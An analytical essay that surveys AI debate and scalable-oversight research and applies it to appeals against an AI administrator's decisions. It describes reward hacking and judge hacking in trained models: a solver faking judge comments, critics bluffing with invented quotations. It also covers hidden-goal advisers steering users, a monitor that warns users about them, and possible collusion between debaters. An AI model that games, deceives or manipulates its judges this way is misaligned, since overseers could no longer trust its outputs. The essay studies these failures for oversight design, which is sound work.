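When the text was hidden, most judges did better after a debate than alone. They did better still when they could simply read the text for themselves. When nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge:

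- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than alone.
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no reliable difference.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse.
- Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the model doing the debating, did worse too.

This suggests that much of debate's early success came from showing the judge hidden evidence. If a panel can understand the evidence, disclosing it may help more than having advocates argue over it. Debate helped little or not at all when the difficulty lay in the reasoning, as it does with the forecast.

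Kenton and colleagues call the usual consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. They also examined "open" consultancies, in which the AI argued for the answer it chose itself. It chose correctly on 84% of the questions with no hidden text. Judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, judges rejected many more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

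Open consultancy resembles a fallible AI investigator more closely than standard consultancy does. Such an investigator might be wrong without lying, so adding a critic could still help.

### People judging AI advocates

Nearly all of those judges were AI models. Carro and colleagues returned to human judges, with a much stronger advocate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Across five experiments, 507 people answered questions about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic airliners.

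Each person chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then either read a debate between two copies of the model or questioned a single copy. Each session had three rounds, and debaters could use at most 100 words a turn. Afterward, each person chose again. The following figures convert the paper's percentages into numbers of people.

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
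|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence before and after | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

The middle rows are the most informative. Debate changed the minds of 35% of the judges who had been wrong and 11% of those who had been right. The lone consultant changed the minds of 41% and 44%, so its influence had almost nothing to do with the truth. It also raised judges' confidence more than debate did. A panel that questioned a single AI advocate could easily become more confident without becoming more likely to be right.

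But the judges in the debates ended up only 57.6% accurate. A coin toss would have scored 50%, and with only 92 judges, the difference could be due to chance. So could the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores. The main evidence for debate is the direction in which people changed their minds. Debate helped most among people who started with a false general belief about the topic, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%.

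Carro and colleagues also sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three, the size of the factory panel. The majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. In separate sessions, discussing the case after reading the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. The factory panel might therefore benefit from recording each member's vote before they discuss the case.

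Carro and colleagues found little support for replacing the human panel with an AI that is weaker than the advocates but easier to trust. Of eight AI judges given no starting belief, only GPT-5.2 improved reliably after a debate, rising from 84.8% to 90.4%. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed the judges to start from a true or a false general belief, GPT-4o gained seven points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten, but the others showed no reliable gain.

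Carro and colleagues' explanation is that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The human judges didn't know many of the facts, which the AI judges probably knew already. The questions were hard because the facts were unfamiliar, and they required no long chains of reasoning. The human result is therefore more relevant to records the panel hasn't seen than to a forecast it can't understand.

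Panels of AI judges had a further weakness when all the members were copies of one model. A member who was right but outnumbered gave in more often than one who was wrong and outnumbered (26% against 18% in panels of three). Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, but they differed in both their models and their assigned personalities, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the reversal.

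### A critic who is free to agree

In most of these debates, one side had to defend a falsehood. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) dropped that requirement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One AI solved a problem and defended its solution. Another instance of the same model, the critic, reviewed the solution and said whether it agreed. A weaker AI then ruled on whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first AI defended its solution without a critic.

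This test is fairer than the standard one because neither procedure requires anyone to lie. The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A computer could check every answer, and the judge could see the problem and the proposed solution.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. They scored the judges out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. They also reviewed the judges' written reasoning to see how often judges that reached the correct verdict had done some checking of their own.

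| Stronger model and judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 7 to 14 points, depending on instructions | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | no reliable gain | 82% | 31% |
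| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | none | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings, mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. In all three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as something to check. For example, a critic might supply an input on which the program fails, and the judge could work through it.

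In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less once they had a critic, and tended to summarise its opinion as if it were a witness's testimony. Because these pairings lacked both a better critic and a judge who kept checking as much, five pairings aren't enough to show whether either condition would have been sufficient alone.

A superhuman critic would easily meet the first condition, because it could judge a forecast far better than the panel. The second would probably become harder to meet as AI systems become more capable, because the panel would be unable to check much of the criticism and would have to take the critic's word for it, as the unsuccessful judges did.

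The critic in this experiment was also very different from a courtroom advocate, because its job was to assess the solution and it could agree with it. In the factory case, it would be closer to an expert whom the panel had asked for a second opinion than to the owner's lawyer. The three successes are therefore evidence for independent criticism, but only indirect evidence for partisan advocacy.

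In the successful pairings, arguments after the opening statements rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Extra rounds may matter more during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that an additional round helped to make up for training a model against a weaker judge.

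### Experts who try to settle their disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced competition between the experts with a method that borrows from human mediation. Two AI experts who have reached different answers look for the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then reconsiders its answer and may adopt the other's. After up to five turns, a weaker AI judge gives a verdict.

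In the factory case, one expert might put the chance of contamination at 8% and another at 3%. If they found that their estimates differed only because they disagreed about the clay layer, the panel could order a borehole. This resembles the British practice of having opposing experts meet.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two experts had initially disagreed and one was right. The results below are averages over the different experts and judges.

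| Procedure | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two experts argue separately, without replying to each other | 57.0% |
| Experts try to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

Choosing at random between the experts' two answers would have scored 50%, so debate gave these judges no useful guidance on which expert to believe. They did better when the experts never replied to each other. This is a poor result for debate, although all the judges in the table were small models (GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B). In a comparison of judges of different strength, the collaborative method beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges and did slightly worse than debate with the stronger ones.

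The collaborative method worked largely by having the experts decide instead of the judge. The experts agreed in all but about a dozen cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. The experiment therefore hardly tested whether a weak judge can settle a crux once the experts have found it. Nearly four in ten verdicts were wrong, mostly because both experts had settled on the wrong answer, which the paper calls an "agreement trap". Always following the better expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%, but a judge would have to know which expert was better.

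Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are broadly honest and follow instructions, which is a much stronger assumption in an appeal against an AI administrator than in a quiz. If the two experts share a blind spot or an interest in protecting the administrator, their agreement will look exactly like a successful resolution. An advocate with a reason to keep objecting protects against this, but will also object when the other side is right.

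### Widening the gap in ability

Most of these experiments use only a few combinations of expert and judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how success changes as the gap in ability between expert and judge grows. They had many AI models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other's supervision, and rated each model's skill in each role. They compared those ratings with the models' general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

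The ratings use Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points higher should win ten games out of eleven. Engels and colleagues used the fitted curves to calculate how often a weaker supervisor would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability. They allowed for a chain of supervisors, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one, and used the number of steps that worked best.

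| Game | Supervisor's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Success in all four games generally falls as the gap grows. In debate it settles at about 50%, which is the success rate of a judge who guesses. A player who guesses almost never wins the other three games, which helps explain why debate seems to do far better than they do. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated benefit of listening to the debate is less than two percentage points.

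The 10.0% result for Backdoor Code is a reason for caution about inquisitorial procedure too. In that task, a weaker model inspects a stronger one's work with no opponent to point out the flaw, much as a human judge might review the administrator's file alone.

More encouragingly, Engels and colleagues found that on their main set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. If that holds for stronger systems, spending money on better judges would be worthwhile, and capable debaters on both sides would largely cancel each other out. This depends on the debaters actually opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

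### Missing: superhuman persuaders and real investigators

None of these experiments tested judges against persuaders far beyond human level. The best liars in the first experiment were students, and Claude Opus 4.5 had to make its case to human judges in 100-word turns. Michael and colleagues argued that greater skill should favour debate, because judges did better when the debaters were skilled humans than when they were GPT-4, and worse when the consultant was human than when it was GPT-4. But these differences weren't statistically reliable. The researchers also warned that there might be dishonest strategies their debaters hadn't discovered.

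Researchers can imitate a wider gap in ability between judge and advocate by using weaker judges, but the results conflict. Gemma 7B did worse after debates than alone in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, and Gemma-3-4B lost 25 points in those by Carro and colleagues. The human judges improved, even though they were probably further behind Claude Opus 4.5 in general ability than most of the AI judges were. People and small language models differ in too many ways for either result to predict how a human panel would cope with a superhuman advocate.

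None of the experiments included an AI investigator that had no side to argue for and could gather new evidence. Consultants in the standard design argue for an assigned answer, and even those who chose their own answers then argued for them. The free critic comes closest, but it only assessed someone else's solution.

Testing an investigator would be fairly simple. Researchers could give an AI one of the science fiction stories, ask it to report the best evidence for both answers, and let the judge send it back to look for more. They could secretly instruct 5%, 20% or 50% of the investigators to favour one answer, then compare how accurate their judges were with how accurate judges were after hearing a debate. That would show how many investigators can be dishonest before judges do better by hearing two partisans.

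## Does partisan AI advocacy favour persuasion over truth?

Advocates win by persuading the arbiter, and being right is only one way to do that. They can also exploit the arbiter's systematic errors, such as a tendency to believe the longer argument. AI researchers call this judge hacking. The fear that partisan advocacy rewards persuasion over truth combines three claims:

1. Advocates gain by persuading the arbiter.
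2. Persuasive skill helps whichever side has it.
3. Persuasive skill helps the side that is wrong more than the side that is right.

The first is true by definition, and there is good evidence for the second. But neither makes a contest between equally skilled advocates misleading, because equal skill cancels out unless it helps the side that is wrong more than the side that is right. If it does, two brilliant advocates could mislead the factory panel more than two mediocre ones.

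### A simple model

An illustrative model separates the effects. Let *p* be the probability that the arbiter picks the true answer. The log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are 0 when the arbiter is right half the time and positive when the arbiter does better than that. Suppose that

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *e* + (*s*ₜ − *s*₋) − *h*

Here *e* is the advantage the evidence gives the true side, *s*ₜ and *s*₋ are the skills of the advocates for the true and false sides, and *h* is the value of any trick that only the false side can use, such as choosing whichever story best fits what the panel already believes, since the true side has to defend what happened. The numbers below are invented, and *e* is 1 throughout.

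| Situation | Log-odds | Arbiter is right |
|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, no trick | 1 | 73% |
| True side more skilled by 1 | 2 | 88% |
| False side more skilled by 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal skill, false side has a trick worth 1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |

Unequal skill lowers the arbiter's accuracy even if the better advocate is equally likely to be on either side. The arbiter is right 69% of the time on average with a skill gap of 1, and only 55% of the time with a gap of 3.

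Whether an 8% risk justifies closing a factory has no true answer, so an advocate's skill can't favour the false side, but it can still decide the case. If the reasons are evenly balanced, an advocate who is one unit more skilled than their opponent will win 73% of the time.

### Persuasive debaters with a text to quote

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that skill can favour the truth. AI debaters argued in the same set-up that Michael and colleagues had used, with a hidden story and marked quotations. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had them write several versions of each argument, then had another model, which didn't know the right answer, pick the version most likely to convince a judge.

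Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 versions of the debaters and rated each one's skill at arguing for right and for wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. Judges were more accurate when they heard more persuasive debaters.

In the simple model, increasing both sides' skill equally changes nothing. The tournament result therefore suggests that skill increased the evidence advantage itself, probably because better debaters found better passages to quote. When human judges chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the debater defending the right answer argued weakly, usually with badly chosen quotations. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael got a similar benefit by training the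 debaters to win.

Khan and colleagues found that the effect reversed when consultants had no opponent, and judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Their explanation is that the models already argued well for correct answers, so extra persuasiveness mostly helped them defend wrong ones.

Khan and colleagues limit their result to disputes in which debaters can offer verified evidence. Without quotations marked as verified, a debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. In addition, the debaters' main advantage over the judge was access to the text, not better reasoning.

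### Rhetoric helps whoever uses it

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested rhetorical tricks on 369 people. Each person read an AI debate about one of four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent character whom many earlier readers had suspected. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit first impressions, add length, include logical fallacies or use impressive jargon. They tried each trick both on the side accusing the culprit and on the side accusing the innocent character.

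The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. No single trick had a reliable effect. If verdicts would otherwise have split evenly, 8.6 points corresponds to about 0.35 in the simple model, less than a quarter of the value for the trick in the table. Even that may overstate the effect of rhetoric in general, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way.

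This experiment supports the claim that persuasive techniques help whoever uses them. It doesn't show that they favour falsehood, because the 8.6 points combine techniques used for the true accusation with those used for the false one.

It is more worrying that being right gave a side so little advantage. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second, so on average they did little better than guessing. When the evidence gives the truthful side almost no advantage, even a weak trick can decide a case. The gap between the two figures is hard to interpret, though, because each story had only one speaking order, and the culprit's accuser may have spoken first in the easier stories.

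Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. The researchers asked about manipulation after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side manipulative because they had already decided against it.

AI judges can be much easier to sway. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 real appeals on which the human judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 versions of AI judges decided between randomly paired arguments. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and over 90% of the time. The merits of the cases can't explain this, because each advocate's side was chosen at random.

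The gap between strong and weak advocates shrank only slightly, if at all, when they all received a summary of the arguments from the real case. This suggests much of the stronger advocates' success came from how they presented their points. Like the value judgement about the factory, these appeals had no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether skill favours the false side.

A judge that seems hard to persuade may simply be bad at judging. GPT-5-nano, a small model running with minimal reasoning, responded less to the advocates' quality than any other judge did. But it changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the arguments. When it was given only an argument against its original answer, it abandoned that answer 82% of the time.

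In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) points out that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable than these models. He worries that persuadable AI judges will favour whoever can afford the best advocate. In the factory case, that party could well be the government.

### What advocates learn from winning

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use, but training can let an advocate discover what works on a particular judge. In 2026 experiments at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. In one version, the solver presented its answer alone, and in the other, a critic attacked the answer. The judge voted eight times, and the solver and critic split the reward in proportion to their votes. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them in this training.

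The lone solver eventually convinced the judge more often while getting fewer problems right. By 30% of the way through training, it was inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic into about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, and with the critic it then held up instead of declining. A solver trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

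However, the critic could use at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In preliminary runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe the longer text. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrain the players.

Instructions alone did not keep the critic honest. One set told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but it lost the reward when it conceded, and later it almost stopped conceding. Rewards could also override bad instructions. When told to give wrong answers, the solver learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

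In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on easier maths problems. With a weak judge, the solver improved more when it faced a critic than when it argued alone. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in its final statement, after the solver's last chance to reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Wells and colleagues blame the critic's advantage in having the last word and a reward it could earn only by attacking. The published curves come from a single random seed, so another run might look different.

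An appeal depends on its verdict, and the verdicts got worse even though the solver's answers improved. Developers who want a better maths model may care mainly about the answers.

The critic's harsh language might also have worked against wrong solutions, but it reduced accuracy because the critic attacked correct ones too. A similar problem could arise in appeals if only one side can use a trick. Suppose the AI administrator is right in 90% of contested cases, and the evidence is worth 1 in the simple model to whichever side is right. If only challengers can use a trick worth 1.5, the panel's overall accuracy falls from 73% to 43%. If only the authority can use it, overall accuracy rises to 87%, but a challenger who is right wins only 38% of the time. Overall accuracy could therefore be high even when people whom the administrator has wronged are very poorly protected.

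A critic may not need to make the most damaging attacks to be useful. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment generated many solutions to each problem and favoured those the judge rated highest. On programming tasks, this made the solver win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic prevented the drop in accuracy, and favouring the critic's most damaging attacks made no measurable difference.

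That might suggest that a court needs objections but not zealous partisans. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not train alongside the solver were no better than no critic. The results may differ because their solver had a whole training run to learn how to get past an unchanging critic, whereas Arcadia Alignment only selected among existing answers. The programming experiments also used few questions, so they might have missed a small benefit from stronger attacks.

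### One adviser, and a second that gives warnings

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that methods which made AI systems more persuasive about politics also tended to make their statements less accurate. It doesn't follow that the false statements were what persuaded people. Nobody in those conversations had the job of pointing out errors, and most people who talk to a persuasive AI also hear no opponent.

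In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers were honest, while others had a hidden goal, such as steering the person to a fund with a high fee. The researchers added a second AI that watched the conversation and privately warned the person about manipulation.

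The decision matched the dishonest adviser's goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. That is a fall of about 1.5 in log-odds, the same size as the trick in the simple model. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser and could not block its messages. Advisers given information about a person's personality and knowledge were not reliably more successful.

Wardens also made people distrust honest advisers, whose success fell by 8.6 points. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated honest advice to seek the highest expected return as manipulation. If all bad decisions are equally harmful, these figures imply that a warden improves decisions overall only when more than about a fifth of advisers are dishonest.

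This is encouraging for a panel that must rely on an AI weaker than the advocates. But the participants already had the candidates' profiles and the funds' odds, so a warning could prompt them to recheck information they understood. The factory panel would have nothing similar to check if it were warned that the forecast might be wrong. The models were also off-the-shelf, and an adviser trained against the warden might learn to avoid triggering its warnings.

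### Whether the panel can check the claim

The results conflict less when we consider what the judges could check. Debaters' skill favoured the true answer when judges could see that quotations were genuine. In the detective debates, the judges had neither the story nor any marked quotations, and arguing for the truth gave debaters almost no advantage. Liu and colleagues found that judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others. Looking for physical evidence may not have made them more accurate, since some stories may have contained clearer physical clues.

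Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly check the mathematics. The critic learned to bluff, often by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely saying that the solver had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. Adding a round in which the solver could reply largely made up for this weakness, but the solver began using capital letters and accusations too.

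A judge's ability to check a claim therefore depends partly on the judge's skill and partly on the evidence. A judge may be able to check a piece of algebra with time to work through it, but not if they have to decide at once. This fits the earlier finding by Elasky and colleagues that critics helped only when they knew more than the judge and the judge kept checking.

In the simple model, greater skill on both sides might either help or hurt. Suppose each extra unit of skill on both sides adds 0.5 to the evidence advantage in a checkable dispute, because the advocates find more evidence that the panel can verify. In an uncheckable dispute, suppose each unit instead adds 0.5 to the value of the false side's tricks.

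| Extra skill on both sides | Panel is right, checkable dispute | Panel is right, uncheckable dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 27% |

The rates are arbitrary, and a real dispute will contain some of each. The answer depends on whether greater skill adds more to the evidence or to the tricks.

An advocate can reuse persuasive tricks in new cases. In the maths experiments, the model's gains at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than gains from training on the correct answers. The researchers suggest this is because the judge makes similar mistakes on every question, while the mathematics changes. An AI advocate that appears in thousands of appeals could likewise learn what panels tend to believe, even though the evidence in each appeal is new. If both sides learn the same lessons, some of the effect will cancel out, but not the effect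 of techniques that only a false case needs, such as a long argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

There are some signs that judges can be harder to persuade of the truth than of a falsehood. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to say whether solutions were correct and rewarded it for being right, and it learned to do this well. Another critic, rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly. Carro and colleagues found mixed results. Outnumbered AI judges gave in more readily when they were right, but debate mostly moved human judges towards the truth.

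None of these experiments shows that falsehood generally has an advantage when advocates are equally able. In the factory case, more skilled advocacy would probably favour the truth about a sensor. The risk is much greater for the forecast, where an advocate has more reason to find the estimate that sounds best to the panel than to find the best estimate.

### An investigator rewarded for approval

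A judge-led inquiry removes the reward for winning a particular side's case, but an AI investigator may still learn to please the panel. The lone solver at Google DeepMind was closer to an investigator than the consultants were, in that it could give any answer while they had to defend one chosen for them. With the judge's approval as its only reward, it learned to impersonate the judge.

Optimising for approval can improve accuracy for a while. The lone solver's accuracy rose before it fell, and in the experiments by Arcadia Alignment, selecting answers by the judge's approval alone raised accuracy on visual puzzles by about 20 percentage points. But it is hard to know when to stop. On a maths problem, researchers can compare the answer with the correct one and notice when accuracy starts to fall, but nobody can do that with a forecast about a town's wells.

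Developers could instead reward an investigator for finding errors that auditors had planted in old files. The critic that learned to recognise correct solutions shows that this kind of training can work when the answers are known. Even then, the investigator might find the truth but fail to convince the panel, unless its report only has to tell the panel where to look.

Pressure to please panels could return after training. If the government renewed a company's contract to supply AI investigators according to how satisfied panels were, the company might adjust its system to write reports that panels like. Human experts who depend on court appointments face a similar pressure.

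Some models also change their answers too easily in conversation. Suttle and Lillis asked AI judges to decide a case, then gave them an argument for the other side. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude changed their answer 55% to 88% of the time when the argument came as a reply to their decision, but only 11% to 44% of the time when they saw the same argument without their earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to training for helpfulness, and say that hearing two opposed advocates largely removes the problem because there is no single user to agree with.

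An investigator with this habit might abandon a correct finding as soon as a panel member questioned it. The panel could test for this by challenging some findings it had already verified and seeing whether the investigator still defended them.

Asking more questions is not a reliable defence by itself. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, human judges who could question the AI debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript.

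## When the decision-maker can out-argue the challenger and the arbiter

Suppose the AI administrator defends its decision before the factory panel so well that it would sound convincing whether the decision was right or wrong. Neither the owner nor the panel can rebut its argument. The panel must first decide how much weight a convincing argument deserves.

### How much a convincing argument is worth

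Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of new evidence. To apply it, the panel compares how often it would hear a convincing argument if the decision were right with how often it would hear one if the decision were wrong. Suppose it starts out thinking that either is equally likely, and that the administrator can make a convincing case for 95% of its right decisions and 90% of its wrong ones. After hearing a convincing case, the panel should put the chance that the decision is right at

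(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 51%

A finding that the panel can check might turn up in 60% of cases where the decision is right and 5% of cases where it is wrong. If the decision initially has a 50% chance of being right, one such finding raises that chance to 92%.

| What the panel gets | If the decision is right | If the decision is wrong | Chance it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing argument | 95% | 90% | 51% |
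| No convincing argument | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| A checkable finding | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| No checkable finding | 40% | 95% | 30% |

The panel would need 46 convincing arguments to match one checkable finding, and only if the arguments were independent, which is unlikely when they all come from one system. The panel would learn more from a failure to convince than from a success, but failures would occur in only 7.5% of cases.

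These rates are invented, but on some subjects present-day AI is already about equally persuasive on either side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, which used GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points, although a fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. Large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against a theory, 16% of whom moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

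Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes the experience of being out-argued. The blogger read a work of pseudohistory and found it obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. The blogger stopped weighing arguments in that field, because sounding good is no evidence that an argument is true if false arguments sound just as good. The blogger concedes a drawback to this defence, which is that only people who never adopt it can discover that something basic is wrong, though they are also easier to talk into dangerous nonsense.

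The panel faces the same dilemma. If it ignores the arguments, it can't be misled by them, but it also learns nothing from them. It would stay at 50%, and the appeal would be decided by whatever rule determines who loses when doubt remains. The panel can partly avoid this problem by treating arguments as suggestions about where to look. If somebody argues that the clay layer has no gap, the panel can disregard how persuasive the argument is and still order a borehole to check.

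How much that helps depends on who makes the suggestions. The owner might face the administrator alone, or both sides might have AI advocates of equal ability. The panel might have its own AI investigator, or an AI might decide the appeal, with a final appeal to a human tribunal.

### An owner without help

An owner who appears alone can still dispute the sensor readings. The owner knows the site and can ask for a fresh sample, and the panel only has to read the laboratory's result. The administrator's skill in argument matters only if it can talk the panel out of taking the sample, so giving owners the right to a fresh sample on request would remove most of the danger.

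This arrangement fails first at the forecast. The owner can say that 8% seems high, but only the administrator can find the wrong assumption among thousands. The panel would hear one side of the argument from a very able speaker. People whom Carro and colleagues tested in that position changed their minds almost regardless of the truth. Nobody would notice the mistake about the clay, even though everybody would see that the contest was unequal.

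The owner is less outmatched on how much risk to accept, because explaining what closure would do to 300 workers requires no knowledge of hydrology. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) uses the term "normative uncertainty" for doubt about what one ought to do, rather than about the facts. For example, a self-driving car's designers could be unsure which manoeuvre it should choose even if it could predict exactly whom each one would injure. The administrator could out-argue everyone present on whether an 8% risk is too much, but its forecasting skill gives it no authority on that question, so the panel might reasonably decline to hear its arguments on it.

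### What human rights law requires

The European Court of Human Rights has treated unequal contests as a question of equality of arms. In *Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993), a Dutch company said its bank had orally agreed to extend its credit. Only the company's managing director and the bank's branch manager had attended the meeting. Dutch law did not let parties testify in their own case, and the Dutch court treated the director as if he were the company, so it heard only the branch manager.

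The European Court found a violation by five votes to four. It said that each party must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, including its evidence, without being at a "substantial disadvantage" to its opponent. The court declined to say that the company would have won if its director had testified. Judge Martens, dissenting, objected that the phrase might suggest a right to equal chances of success, whereas equality of arms could only mean an equal opportunity to put arguments and evidence to the court.

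In *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights considered a much larger gap between the parties. McDonald's had sued two campaigners for libel over a leaflet, and they had to prove that the leaflet's claims were true. One was a bar worker who earned about £65 a week, and the other was an unwaged single parent. McDonald's spent an estimated £10 million or more on lawyers, while the campaigners could not get legal aid because it did not cover libel. The trial took 313 days, with 130 witnesses and about 40,000 pages of documents.

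The British government replied that volunteer lawyers had helped and that the judges had been generous. The trial judge had reworded the campaigners' questions to witnesses, and the Court of Appeal had done its own research. The European Court decided that in a case this complex, none of that could replace sustained representation by an experienced lawyer who knew the case. The court did not demand total equality and left states free to choose other remedies, such as a simpler procedure.

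That is a reason to doubt that a sympathetic panel could make up for the owner's weakness. The British judges could at least follow the evidence on diet and food safety, but the factory panel would be trying to help the owner with a forecast that neither of them understands.

Equality of arms is also limited because it concerns only how the parties compare with each other and sets no requirement for the arbiter. Two equally able superhuman advocates would satisfy it even if the panel could follow neither.

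### The same records, budget and model

For AI advocates, equality would have to cover at least three things: access to records, computing budget and the model itself.

Access to records has the clearest basis in existing law. According to legalblog.ie's *Equality of Arms*, the Strasbourg court has found breaches where an opponent had significantly better access to relevant information. For the factory owner, access would have to mean the ability to rerun the forecast with different assumptions, because reading the printout would not show which assumptions mattered.

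The computing budget limits how much an advocate can test. If the owner can afford to test only 500 of the forecast's 5,000 assumptions, an advocate that picks them at random has a 10% chance of testing the one about the clay. Even equal budgets for the appeal might leave the owner at a disadvantage, because the authority has already paid to build the forecast and knows which parts are fragile.

People can fail to notice when a weaker model represents them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Some runs randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet people rated the two models' deals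 as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly balanced. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no reliable difference, so instructing a weak advocate to argue more forcefully probably wouldn't make up for its weakness.

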